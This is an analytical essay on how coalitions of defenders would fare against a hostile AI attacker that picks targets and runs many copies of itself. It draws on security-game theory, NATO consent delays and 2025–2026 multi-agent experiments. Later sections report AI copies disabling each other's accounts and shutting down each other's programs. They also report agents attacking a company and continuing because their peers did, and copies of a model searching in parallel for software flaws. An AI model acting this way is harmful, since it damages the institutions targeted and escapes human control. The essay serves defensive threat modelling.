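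A member may be able to stop depending on the weakest link. Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, so everyone's protection depends on the lowest dyke. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objected that a nervous islander could build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side facing the neighbour. If two people share a square island equally, this takes three side-lengths of dyke instead of two. If the neighbour then protects the remaining coast, the two have built five side-lengths, one more than if they had cooperated. A hospital can do something similar by cutting its records system off from suppliers and partners. It pays more and loses some convenience, but it no longer depends on the strength of their passwords.

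### When a neighbour's neglect makes caution pointless

Carelessness can spread because it lowers the value of other people's care. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) showed this in *Interdependent Security* with an example of two airlines that pass luggage to each other. An airline that does not screen its bags has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bomb that destroys its own plane. There is a 20 per cent chance that a bomb from an unscreened airline will reach the other one. A loss costs 1,000 and screening costs 95. Screening covers only the bags that an airline checks in itself.

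Screening costs an airline 95. It reduces the airline's expected loss by 100 if the other airline also screens, but by only 80 if the other does not, because the plane may blow up anyway. Screening is therefore worth the cost only if the other airline does it too. The airlines could end up in either of two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing course alone). Either both screen, at a cost of 95 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. The price of anarchy is 1 in the first outcome and 2.9 in the second.

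The problem is worse in computer networks than in airlines, because one compromised machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb in a suitcase destroys only one plane. With the same numbers and twelve members, protection is worth 100 to a member if the other eleven have it and 8.6 if none of them do. If nobody buys it, each member saves 95 but expects to lose 923, so the price of anarchy is almost 10.

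Kunreuther and Heal considered several remedies. A tax on unprotected members can make protection worthwhile whatever the others do, but with these numbers it must exceed 15 for the two airlines and 86 for the network of twelve. A single insurer covering everyone would reward a member for preventing losses to the others, but competing insurers would not, since each pays only for its own customers' losses. An industry association could refuse bags from airlines that don't screen, just as a bank could refuse connections from unprotected partners.

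Persuading every member may not be necessary. If a subsidy cut the price of protection from 95 to 60, the last three members of the network would buy it unprompted once the other nine had done so. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the analysis to members that differ from one another and worked out when a few of them can lead the rest to follow in this way. So a coalition might start with the members whose carelessness endangers the most others, though they may not be the most willing to go first.

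In these models, a bomb is equally likely to turn up whether or not the airline has bought scanners. Kunreuther and Heal noted that burglars, by contrast, respond to defences. A burglar who sees a sign advertising an alarm moves on to a house without one, so each householder's protection harms the neighbours. A hostile AI that studied its targets before choosing would behave more like the burglar.

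### An attacker that picks its target

Airports and the US air marshal service have used game theory to plan patrols against an attacker who observes them before striking, but the models behind those plans assumed that one defender protected all the targets. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) divides the targets among several defenders. In its simplest game, n defenders guard one target each. Each target is worth v to its defender and nothing to the others. Guarding a target full-time costs c, and guarding it part of the time costs proportionally less. The attacker observes how well each target is guarded and strikes the least protected one, choosing at random among ties.

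In an example with twelve defenders, each has a target worth v = 10 and can guard it all the time at a cost of c = 2. If nobody guards anything, the attacker destroys one target and the group loses 10, or 0.83 each on average. But any defender can escape that risk by guarding 1 per cent of the time, which costs 0.02 and sends the attacker elsewhere. The other eleven then have the same reason to guard slightly more, and the increases stop only when all twelve guard all the time, at a total cost of 24. None of them can safely stop, because saving 2 would mean losing 10 for certain. The group would lose least by guarding nothing and sharing the loss of one target, so the price of anarchy is 24/10 = 2.4.

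The price of anarchy is nc/v whenever guarding a target is worth the cost to its owner but guarding all the targets costs more than one target is worth. It grows in proportion to the number of defenders, reaching 4.8 with twenty-four. It also grows with the number of targets each defender guards. If each of the twelve defenders has four targets, they fully guard all 48 and spend 96 to avoid losing 10. With six or more targets each, no outcome is stable, even if the defenders randomize, because someone can always gain by changing strategy.

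In NATO, one ally's spending protected the others, but here each defender's spending exposes the others, so they spend too much on defence. An attacker that struck at random would not cause this overspending, because guarding would then cost 2 to remove an expected loss of 0.83, and the defenders would rightly leave their targets open. The attacker makes them waste 14, without spending anything itself, by watching their defences and choosing where to strike.

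That is an advantage over a divided defence, but it doesn't come from coordinating well, since a single burglar has it too. Unity would matter more for an attacker with many parts. In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) modelled a group of attackers who need only one strong attempt to break a defence that is only as good as its weakest member. The attackers free ride on one another too, and those who would gain most from success sometimes leave the whole attempt to one who would gain less. AI copies with a single goal would give the job to whichever of them could do it best.

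Defenders could try to hide their precautions so that the attacker can't compare them. But then defenders would again be paying for protection that also benefits others. Kunreuther and Heal cite Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt's study of LoJack, a concealed tracking device for cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it discourages theft in general, and the owners who pay for it receive less than a tenth of the total benefit.

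The advice to leave everything unguarded also depends on the attacker being able to hit only one target. If it can hit two of the twelve at once, leaving them all open costs 20 and the price of anarchy falls to 1.2. If it can hit three or more, leaving them open costs at least 30, so guarding all twelve for 24 is the best choice for the group as well. Against an AI system that can attack many places at once, the supposed over-protection could be the right level of defence.

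Lou and colleagues found that the price of anarchy no longer grows without limit once a target costs its owner something even when nobody attacks it. If each of the twelve targets has a running cost of 1, separate defenders bear a total cost of 36, compared with an optimum of 22. That ratio is 1.6, and it never exceeds 3 however many defenders join. But the twelve still waste 14, as before, and each new member still adds 2 to the waste. The ratio is smaller only because both totals now include running costs, which cooperation cannot avoid.

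### When damage spreads between targets

If damage can spread from one target to the next, a defender that secures its own targets also helps protect its neighbours', but makes the attacker more likely to choose them. Lou and colleagues simulated this on artificial networks of 64 targets, with the number of defenders ranging from one to 64. They searched for approximately stable outcomes by letting the defenders repeatedly adjust to one another.

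When the links between targets were weak, dividing the network among a few defenders made almost no difference, but dividing it among very many led to over-protection, as in the simple game. When the links were strong, a moderate number of defenders did worst because they protected far too little. Protection came close to the optimum again when every target had its own defender.

A defender with one target keeps adding protection to push the attacker elsewhere. A defender with several targets gains less from this, because the attacker may move to another of its own targets, or to a neighbour's target from which the damage spreads back. The central targets that most need guarding also tend to lie along the borders between defenders, where each defender has some reason to leave the expense to the others. When every target has its own defender, the defence does well because two effects happen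 to offset each other. Each defender adds protection to divert the attacker, but also underprotects its target because it ignores the harm that would spread to its neighbours. These effects may not balance in a real coalition.

On three pieces of real power networks, most ways of dividing control came close to the optimum. The main fault was over-protection, which appeared only when control was highly divided. If this holds for larger grids, merging grid operators would improve protection less than the simple game suggests, and merging a fully divided but tightly linked system into a few large blocks could make protection worse.

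All these games leave out speed. The defenders choose their defences once, and the attacker sees all of those choices before it strikes. No defender notices an intrusion in progress, warns a neighbour or disconnects a machine, so a coalition that responds in ten minutes does no better than one that takes ten days. The order of moves in effect gives the attacker unlimited speed, because it always knows the current defences and strikes before they can change.

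Lou and colleagues also leave out learning. In a real campaign, the first hospital breached could tell the others how the attacker got in. Its report would be another collective good, but many organizations are reluctant to report breaches. Lou and colleagues also assume that an attack ends when it meets a guarded target, so the attacker learns nothing from failing. An AI system that failed at a bank could use what it had found there to attack a hospital next.

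## How long a coalition takes to decide and act

An attack that unfolds over hours gives the defenders a chance to respond before it is over. Suppose the hospital's records system starts to fail. Somebody has to notice that this isn't an ordinary fault (detection). The hospital has to tell the bank and the grid operator what it has seen (sharing), and the three have to work out that their problems have one cause (joint interpretation). Everyone with a say has to agree to a response (consent), and technicians have to carry it out (action). Response time is the sum of these five stages, minus any time saved by overlapping them.

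### What delays each stage

Detection needs the least cooperation, since a hospital can watch its own machines. Sharing information can take much longer. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Yugoslav forces' violence against Albanians in Kosovo. According to *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a RAND study (Lambeth, 2001), drones sent pictures of targets to the air operations centre in Italy in real time, but the centre had trouble forwarding them to the squadrons before they were out of date, partly because the data links had too few channels. US officials also withheld fresh target information from allies while arguing over who should see it.

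The equipment allowed faster targeting. Once, a U-2 spy plane photographed a reported missile site and sent the picture to California, where analysts worked out the coordinates. The results reached a fighter's cockpit just as the pilot was turning towards the target. Lambeth regards such cases as exceptions.

Sometimes a member is not allowed to share information at all. In NATO's later war in Afghanistan, the German parliament barred German troops from the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation. Auerswald and Saideman explain in *NATO at War* that Germany therefore could not share pictures from its reconnaissance planes with anyone who might use them for counter-terrorism. This was a problem because the United States and Britain, the largest contributors to the NATO force, took part in both operations.

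A coalition can be slow to agree on what information means even when all its members have it. During the Kosovo campaign, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, wanted to concentrate on Yugoslav troops in Kosovo. His air commander, General Michael Short, thought those troops were too well hidden and wanted to bomb power plants and ministries in and around Belgrade. They argued in video conferences for weeks. Both were American officers, so a single country's military could have had the same dispute.

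Action takes longer if nobody has prepared for it. GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a review by the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the American task force overseeing much of the campaign drew most of its staff from a naval headquarters, and that most of them had little experience with combat operations. They learned on the job, and some officers said the task force needed weeks to become efficient.

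### Boyd's loop and its critics

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a theorist of strategy, devised the decision loop and made the best-known argument that speed wins conflicts. He called the loop's four steps observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means using experience, training and habit to fit new observations into a picture of what is going on.

Boyd started from air combat in the Korean War, where American pilots in F-86 fighters claimed about ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every F-86 they lost, although the MiG climbed better. Boyd attributed this to the F-86's wider canopy view and powered controls, which let its pilot see more and change manoeuvre sooner. After a few changes, the MiG pilot was responding to a position the F-86 had already left. Boyd extended this to whole armies. He argued that the side that observes, decides and acts faster keeps making the other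 side's understanding of the situation out of date, until the slower side's actions no longer fit the situation and its parts stop working together.

In Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop, a coalition has most trouble orienting, which requires its members to share and interpret information, and deciding, which requires their consent. On Boyd's account, an attacker that moves to new servers every three hours would always be ahead of a coalition that needs six hours to agree on which servers to block.

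Later historians put the F-86's record well below ten to one, and many of its pilots were better trained than their opponents. The theory is also hard to test outside air combat. Nobody can easily count an army's loops, so it is tempting to conclude afterward that the winner must have had the faster one.

Other critics object to the popular view of the loop as a race. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer who wrote a long study of Boyd's ideas, argued that Boyd cared at least as much about the quality of orientation as about speed. A grid operator that quickly disconnects the wrong district makes things worse. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer pointed out that the loop leaves out the delay between an action and its effect. During the Kosovo air campaign, photographs of bombed targets often arrived late, which delayed decisions about whether to bomb them again. Deciding faster would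 not have helped, because the planners had no new information until the photographs arrived.

A coalition has local loops as well as the joint one. The hospital can disconnect its own machines in minutes, while the joint loop takes a day. An attacker has to outpace the local loops too, and a slow joint loop helps it only where local action isn't enough, as with the power cut.

### A model of consent

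How long consent takes depends on whom the coalition has to ask and in what order. Purely as an illustration, suppose each of n institutions takes an independent, exponentially distributed time with mean t to answer a request. An institution that hasn't answered yet is then as likely to answer in the next minute as it was in the first. With a mean of two hours, half the answers arrive within 83 minutes, but one in twenty takes more than six hours.

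If the request goes from one institution to the next, the average total is nt. If it goes to all of them at once and all must agree, the coalition waits for the slowest. With twelve answers outstanding, the first arrives after t/12 on average. The next takes another t/11, and so on, until the last institution takes a further t by itself. The total is

t(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

If any institution may act on its own authority, action starts when the first one is ready, after t/n. The table uses a mean of two hours. For its last column, suppose that the attacker changes its methods at random times, once every three hours on average, and that each change makes the coalition's plan useless.

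| Consent rule | Average wait, 12 members | Average wait, 24 members | Chance that the plan of 12 members is still good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree, asked in turn | 24 hours | 48 hours | 0.2% |
| All must agree, asked at once | 6.2 hours | 7.6 hours | 16% |
| A majority must agree, asked at once | 1.6 hours | 1.5 hours | 59% |
| Any one may act | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 95% |

The consent rule matters much more than the number of members. Doubling the membership adds less than an hour and a half to the wait if the coalition asks everybody at once, while asking twelve members one at a time rather than all at once adds almost 18 hours. The slowest rule takes n² times as long as the fastest, which is 144 times for twelve members. When all twelve must consent and are asked at once, the wait is 6.2 hours, and the last member to answer accounts for two of them. Proceeding with eleven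 consents would therefore save about a third of the wait.

Some requests take much longer than the average. When a coalition asks twelve members at the same time and all of them must agree, one request in ten takes more than nine and a half hours.

The relative gain is smaller when the other four stages are included. If those stages take ten hours in total, the response takes 34 hours if members consent one after another, 16 hours if they are all asked at once, and just over ten hours if any member may act alone. After that, the coalition would save more time by speeding up sharing and interpretation.

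The model also assumes that every member eventually approves. If each of twelve members independently approves 95 per cent of good proposals, only 54 per cent of those proposals get unanimous approval, and the rest go back for bargaining. Letting any member act alone is the fastest rule, but if each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless fault for an attack, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one of the twelve acts on a false alarm.

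In practice, delays are often correlated because members wait for the same thing. Suppose all twelve need the same intelligence report, which takes an average of one hour to arrive, and each then needs another hour on average to decide. Getting consent from each member in turn now takes 13 hours, and seeking it from all of them at once takes 4.1 hours, but action by any one member takes 65 minutes instead of ten. If the whole two-hour delay were shared, every rule would take two hours. Correlation therefore helps a coalition that needs unanimity and removes most of the advantage of letting any member act. An attacker that disabled the defenders' common messaging system, or struck on a public holiday, would lengthen the shared delay, and changing the consent rule would not shorten it.

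Members may also delay one another. If nobody wants to answer before seeing what the others say, they will answer one at a time, even when the request went to everyone at once.

A single institution may also need approval from several people. If the bank must ask three directors in turn, and each takes two hours on average, the bank alone needs about six hours, roughly as long as the other eleven institutions together.

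### Target approval over Kosovo

NATO's campaign over Kosovo is an unusually well-documented case of a coalition that had to agree on its actions while fighting. The alliance had 19 members and made its main decisions unanimously. It began bombing on 24 March 1999 with about 50 approved targets, which it expected to hit within two days. By the end of the first week, it had still approved only 100 targets.

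Lambeth describes how a new target got onto the list:

1. Analysts at an American intelligence centre in England collected the latest information about possible targets.
2. Planners at two headquarters, in Belgium and Germany, judged the military value of each target and the risk to civilians, and lawyers checked it against the laws of war.
3. A target board made a recommendation to the task force commander, Admiral James Ellis, in Naples.
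4. Ellis reviewed the target and passed it to Clark, who also reviewed each one personally.
5. Approved targets went back to Ellis, who had two further staffs choose aiming points and weapons.

American or NATO political authorities could still withdraw a target after all this. GAO found that reviews above the commanding general often added two weeks. Of the 778 fixed targets he approved, about ten a day during the campaign, 495 also needed higher approval. More than 150 targets had still not been approved when the war ended.

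These reviewers mostly worked one after another, which is the slowest arrangement in the model. If four of them had shared the two weeks equally, each would have taken three and a half days. Asking all four at once would have cut the wait to about a week, but the other three would have wasted work on targets that the first reviewer would have rejected.

According to Lambeth, NATO's nineteen governments voted on phases of the campaign and on new categories of target, not on each target. From 30 March only the United States, Britain and France reviewed individual aiming points, mainly those that were politically sensitive or close to civilians. After the first week the alliance also gave Clark blanket approval for broad classes such as air defences and troops in the field. Later in the campaign the commanding general could approve mobile targets himself, and fixed ones where he expected fewer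 than 20 civilian casualties. In a written answer published by the UK Parliament (1999), a defence minister said Clark selected targets under authority delegated by the alliance's council. NATO kept all nineteen members and limited what they had to vote on, but the remaining reviews still took a long time.

The delays also made the attacks less coherent. One officer told GAO that planners had submitted several targets at an oil refinery to stop its production. They got approval for only some, so the refinery kept partly running. Commanders recalled some aircraft in flight because a target had lost its approval. The United States also kept a separate schedule for its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles that it did not share with its allies. American planes sometimes appeared without warning on the screens of NATO's radar aircraft.

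Some senior American officials told GAO that the war lasted two to three times as long as it would have without the allies' concerns. One thought that a more decisive campaign would have lasted a few weeks. These officials had wanted a different campaign, and nobody can check their estimates because NATO never fought it.

The officials also objected more to gradual escalation than to waiting for signatures. They thought escalating gradually had given Yugoslav forces time to adapt and had led Yugoslavia's government to doubt NATO's resolve. RAND's *Operation Allied Force* traces the rejection of a ground invasion and the strict rules on bombing to the need for unanimity. Requiring consent apparently did more harm by limiting the alliance to a cautious plan than through the delay from the two-week reviews, and a faster procedure would only have approved the same plan sooner.

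Having allies only partly explains the slow start. NATO had also expected a short war and had no working system for developing and reviewing targets until late April. Some American officials doubted that the campaign would have started if certain allies had known it would last almost three months. The US defence secretary and the chairman of the joint chiefs told the Senate that the campaign could not have happened without the allies' bases, airspace and political support.

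The outcome of Operation Allied Force counts against a simple reading of Boyd, in which the side that decides faster wins. Yugoslavia had one government and could disperse its troops without asking anyone, while NATO needed weeks to settle on a plan. Short, in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, recalled that his aircraft flew more than 38,000 sorties without losing a pilot and that Yugoslavia then accepted all of NATO's terms. NATO could act slowly because Yugoslavia could not seriously damage it in the meantime, but the expulsions of people from Kosovo continued while NATO looked for targets.

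### Calling home from Afghanistan

A coalition member that has joined an operation can still reserve the right to decide what its own people do. In Afghanistan, each country's contingent included an officer who held its "red card" and could tell the NATO commander that the country would not take part in a mission. Saideman and Auerswald's *Comparing Caveats* examines the instructions behind these refusals, which soldiers call caveats. NATO commanders knew of 50 to 80 such caveats. Some contingents could not leave their region, and others could fire only in self-defence. An officer whose instructions did not make clear whether the contingent could take part had to telephone home.

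Calls to national capitals sometimes took a long time. A Canadian general who led the NATO effort in Kabul in 2004 sometimes waited 24 hours or more for answers from Ottawa, and on a few occasions had to look for another country's troops. In 2008, after a mass prison escape, a French training team and the Afghan battalion it accompanied arrived about 24 hours late because the team needed permission from Paris. Canadian officers said the delay significantly affected an important operation.

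These incidents are recollections from about 85 interviews, many of them anonymous, and they don't show how long the average call took. Another Canadian general found that Ottawa almost always approved his requests, often at once. Many quick answers and a few very slow ones roughly match the exponential model's assumption.

Canada changed its rule in 2005, when General Rick Hillier became head of the armed forces. Until then its commanders had needed approval from home for any operation with a substantial risk. When Hillier was NATO's commander in Kabul, a Canadian colonel following instructions from Ottawa had refused him the use of Canadian troops. Under the new rule, officers could act first and explain afterwards. One of them described it as "notification, not approval", and his successor reckoned he could make 99 per cent of operational decisions on the spot.

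The alliance had not shrunk, and Canada had a minority government before and after the change. Canada was also taking on much harder fighting, which would normally make a government more cautious. This is the best evidence in the Afghan record that the consent rule can matter more than the number of partners, although it comes largely from officers who welcomed their new freedom.

Some caveats, the restrictions that nations place on their troops, don't cause delays because commanders know about them and can plan around them. Commanders have kept spreadsheets of these restrictions since at least the NATO operation in Bosnia in the 1990s. In Afghanistan, Germany kept its troops almost entirely in the north, so when Afghan battalions with German trainers went to fight elsewhere, the trainers stayed behind. That made the force less coherent, but nobody had to wait for a decision.

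Vague permission can be harder to plan with than a clear refusal. At a summit in Riga in 2006, countries with caveats agreed that NATO could use their troops anywhere in Afghanistan "in extremis". Auerswald and Saideman note that nobody was sure what this meant, so commanders still could not count on those troops. Unwritten caveats are even worse, because coalition partners may discover them only during an operation.

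Domestic politics in the member states is part of the explanation. Saideman and Auerswald compared 16 countries that had each sent more than 500 troops to Afghanistan. Eight were governed by party coalitions for at least part of the war, and all of these except Denmark imposed significant caveats. The other eight varied much more. Each party in a governing coalition can demand conditions for its support, and the resulting bargain is hard to reopen. In *NATO in Afghanistan*, Auerswald and Saideman (2014) drew on more than 250 interviews and again found that coalition governments controlled their troops differently from presidents and single-party governments. An alliance of twelve states may therefore depend on the consent of several dozen parties and officials. But some of the governments that imposed caveats would have sent no troops at all without them.

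### From separate sectors to an "edge" organization

Researchers working for NATO developed a five-level maturity model for command and control to classify how closely the members of a coalition work together. The levels differ in how far members hand decision rights to the group, how freely they communicate and how widely they share information.

| Level | How the members work | What it would mean for the hospital, the bank and the grid operator |
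|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | Each pursues its own plan and may get in the others' way | The operator cuts power while the hospital is restoring its records |
| De-conflicted | They divide up the work so as not to collide | The operator promises not to touch the hospital's district before noon |
| Coordinated | They keep separate plans but link them | The hospital times its restart to fit the operator's schedule |
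| Collaborative | They develop one shared plan and pool some resources | A joint team decides the order of repairs for all three |
| Edge | Anyone with the relevant information may act, within a shared aim | A hospital technician who spots the attacker's server blocks it for everybody |

"Edge" refers to the people in an organization who deal with events directly. The levels measure how closely members work together, and the model assigns no times to them. A de-conflicted coalition can act quickly as long as each problem stays within one member's sector, because that member doesn't need the others' consent. NATO worked this way for much of the wars in Kosovo and Afghanistan. It divided the airspace over Kosovo into boxes and let only a few aircraft into each at a time, and it put Germany in charge of the north of Afghanistan. The arrangement fails when an attack crosses sector boundaries,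 as the attack on the hospital, the bank and the grid does.

The researchers first presented the levels as a ladder with edge at the top, but later changed their view. NATO's follow-up report, *C2 Agility*, is about the ability to bring about, cope with or exploit changes in circumstances. Edge is sometimes the wrong approach, and a mature coalition is one that can move between the levels as the situation requires. In January 2026, NATO (2026) still listed speed and agility in decision-making among the pressures on the alliance.

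Laboratory experiments allow a more direct comparison. The US Defense Department's command-and-control research programme sponsored ELICIT, a computer game in which 17 players try to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, where it is and when the attack will come. Each player starts with a different four of the game's 68 short facts and can send a fact to another player or post it on a shared web page.

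In the hierarchical version, twelve players work in four teams, one for each question. Each team has a leader, and a coordinator oversees all four teams. Team members can open only their own team's page, and only the coordinator can open all of them. The edge version has no leaders, and everybody can open every page. In the hierarchical version, a player on the "where" team who receives a fact about the date may not know who needs it, but in the edge version the player can post it on the "when" page.

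In early trials at the US Naval Postgraduate School, the edge groups tended to solve the problem sooner. Radner's work on processing networks would suggest this result, since information has to pass through the coordinator in the other groups. But 17 people can read 68 short facts in a few minutes, so the reading that a coordinator saves them matters little in this game.

ELICIT tests only how people share and interpret information. The players all want the right answer, nobody has to approve it, and a wrong one does no harm. In the Kosovo campaign, the long waits came after the analysts had finished. Edward Powley and Mark Nissen, who also used ELICIT, concluded that people who cannot trust one another should keep to a hierarchy. A bank that suspects its partners of leaking, or of having an intruder in their systems, has good reason to withhold some of what it knows.

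## Whether an AI attacker escapes coordination costs

The governments that fought together over Kosovo and in Afghanistan wanted partly different things, and each kept the right to refuse. An attacker made of copies of one AI model might have neither problem. Coordination would then take only as long as the copies need to inform one another, which could be seconds.

### What copies of one model can share

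Dwarkesh Patel makes a strong case for this kind of unity in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, though he writes about companies, not attackers. He imagines a firm whose workers and managers are all AI systems. A human firm that wants a second engineer as good as its best one has to find and train somebody, while an AI firm can copy the engineer, or a whole successful team, for the price of the computing power. Copies of the chief executive replace the middle managers, so nobody puts private interests ahead of the firm's.

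The copies also pool what they learn. A central model absorbs their experience through summaries, changes to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or direct readings of their internal states. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

If so, in the hospital attack, one copy could spend a night learning the hospital's network and then start fifty more that knew everything it knew. None would need wages, a contract or persuading.

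Patel was only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms would work, and he was writing about future systems that can do almost any human job. He also suggests in a footnote that copies might do better to keep writing to each other, because compressing a thought forces them to extract what matters. Researchers have at least begun to study direct exchange of internal states. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026), on the security of such links, cites two 2026 papers on language models that communicate this way.

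### One model, several goals

Copies with the same weights can still have different goals, because much of an AI agent's purpose comes from its instructions and what it has seen so far. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of one of the company's Claude models. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. The copies soon assumed somebody was sabotaging their work. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs.

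Anthropic ran this 120 times per model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one copy had first locked the others out.

An attacker could avoid this conflict by telling its copies about one another, but conflicts that arise as the plan changes would be harder to avoid. For example, a copy with orders to keep spying on the hospital's network has a reason to obstruct one with orders to shut the network down.

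Copies of an AI can also come to act together without a common plan. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that whatever leads one copy to misbehave in a given situation is likely to affect the others too. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training models to work as subordinates of other agents made them more willing to defer. If so, training agents for teamwork may make unified attackers more likely.

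### What copies lose by dividing the facts

Even agents with a single owner misread messages, botch handovers and pass on errors, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Researchers can measure the resulting loss in performance by comparing one copy of an agent that has all the facts with several copies that have the same goal but divide those facts among them.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested AI models on 32 kinds of puzzle that a single copy of a model can usually solve. They compared the score of one copy holding all the facts with the score of two copies each holding half. The difference is the loss from decentralization in Marschak's theory of teams. Across eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weakest lost about half their success, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. Pairs that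 failed had often invented facts, not asked for missing ones, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at these habits recovered a substantial part of the loss, so at least that part did not come from a deep inability to cooperate.

*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) tested newer models in a harder game, in which three copies of a model defuse a bomb together. One can see the bomb but not hear, one has the manual but can only gesture, and one can cut the wires but not see. Teams of GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded 41 per cent of the time, while a single copy with all three roles succeeded 90 per cent of the time. The Luna teams did especially badly when a light on the bomb changed colour every round, because a correct instruction could be out of date by the time it arrived. Teams of Gemini-3.8-Flash succeeded 86 per cent of the time overall. Most attackers would let their copies talk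 to each other, but a copy inside a closed hospital network might see a lot and be able to send out very little.

Copies also lead each other to wrong conclusions. Anthropic gave groups of four a choice in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and groups of other Claude models 17 to 36 per cent, although a single copy with all the facts was nearly always right. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which two agents without internet access compared notes and concluded that nobody on the team could look up the answer. They happened to be right, but the same exchange can make a team stop searching when one member has access that it hasn't discovered.

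In the 1,620 experiments reported in *Silo-Bench* (2026), agents readily exchanged information but often failed to combine it. On the most complex tasks, coordination overhead cancelled the entire gain from working in parallel. Groups in which a leader emerged spontaneously did worse on complex tasks, which fits the overloaded hub better than Bolton and Dewatripont's efficient centre, where deputies are in place before the centre needs them.

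### When more copies help

Dividing up the work causes further trouble if the parts have to fit together. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software. The agents could message each other but not see each other's work. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25 per cent of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent adding both features. In a smaller test, the success rate fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four.

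The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashes over who edited which lines but did not significantly raise the success rate. The researchers examined 50 failures and attributed 42 per cent to agents that had heard a partner's plan but acted as if they hadn't, and 32 per cent to agents that didn't do what they had promised. An attacker could let its copies inspect one another's work, which would prevent some of these failures.

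In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with small teams organized in four different ways, on six kinds of task. They used nine models, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget.

| Organization | Success, all tasks | Financial analysis | Step-by-step planning | Turns of reasoning |
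|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47% | 35% | 57% | 7 |
| Separate agents, results pooled at the end | 37% | 55% | 17% | 11 |
| Agents debate as equals | 48% | 61% | 33% | 26 |
| Coordinator directs the others | 46% | 63% | 28% | 28 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact | 45% | 60% | 35% | 44 |

Teams of agents did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another read the news. In the planning tasks, each step depended on the last, so the teams created unnecessary subtasks and used up their budget discussing them.

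Kim and colleagues report that errors multiply 17.2 times when agents work separately and 4.4 times under a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of failed tasks rose much less, from 53 per cent for one agent to 63 per cent for separate agents and 54 per cent with a coordinator. An earlier study by Cemri and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, identified 14 types of failure, which Kim and colleagues group into poor specifications, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking.

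The fixed budget also means that each agent in a larger team can do less reasoning, whereas an attacker with plenty of computing power could give every copy as large a budget as a lone agent gets. The study's most statistically robust finding was that a team adds little once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Better models may therefore reduce an attacker's overhead by letting one copy do what used to take a team.

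In a later experiment, reported in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between one and 32 agents build web applications using a single model, Kimi K2. The amount of text processed per agent was lowest at around eight agents. This does not establish eight as the ideal team size, because the total amount of text rose with every increase in team size and the measure does not account for the quality of the result.

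Much of a cyberattack is searching for flaws, which copies of an AI can do in parallel. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 while processing 27 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Copies working separately on assigned sections found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's finds lay outside those sections, and within them the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The forum produced no clear gain in efficiency there, but the copies did not hinder one another either, so the assumption of negligible overhead looks roughly right for this part of an attack.

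### Whether newer models coordinate better

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025 and are several releases behind the strongest current models, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do now. The *Sanzaru* results date from October 2026 but mostly cover the faster, cheaper models in each family. Anthropic's comparisons across model generations better show the direction of change.

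In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 copies of the same AI model spent twelve hours building a computer game. With 80 copies, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly because their copies avoided editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5 completed most of its changes while its copies worked on shared files. All the games were bad, so this is progress in working together more than in producing a good result.

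More capable AI models don't always coordinate better. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of identical models in a survival game where some tasks require players to act at the same moment or finish what another has started. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 14 per cent of the reward for ordinary tasks and GPT-5.4 earned 12 per cent, but for tasks needing coordination, Gemini earned 17.5 per cent and GPT-5.4 only 4.2 per cent. A team of three of the researchers earned 22 per cent of the total reward, well above any model, in less than a twentieth of the allotted steps.

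Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) also found that capability did not predict cooperation. Some capable models withheld information although they had instructions to help and lost nothing by sharing it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed to coordinate in most of the very simple games they played.

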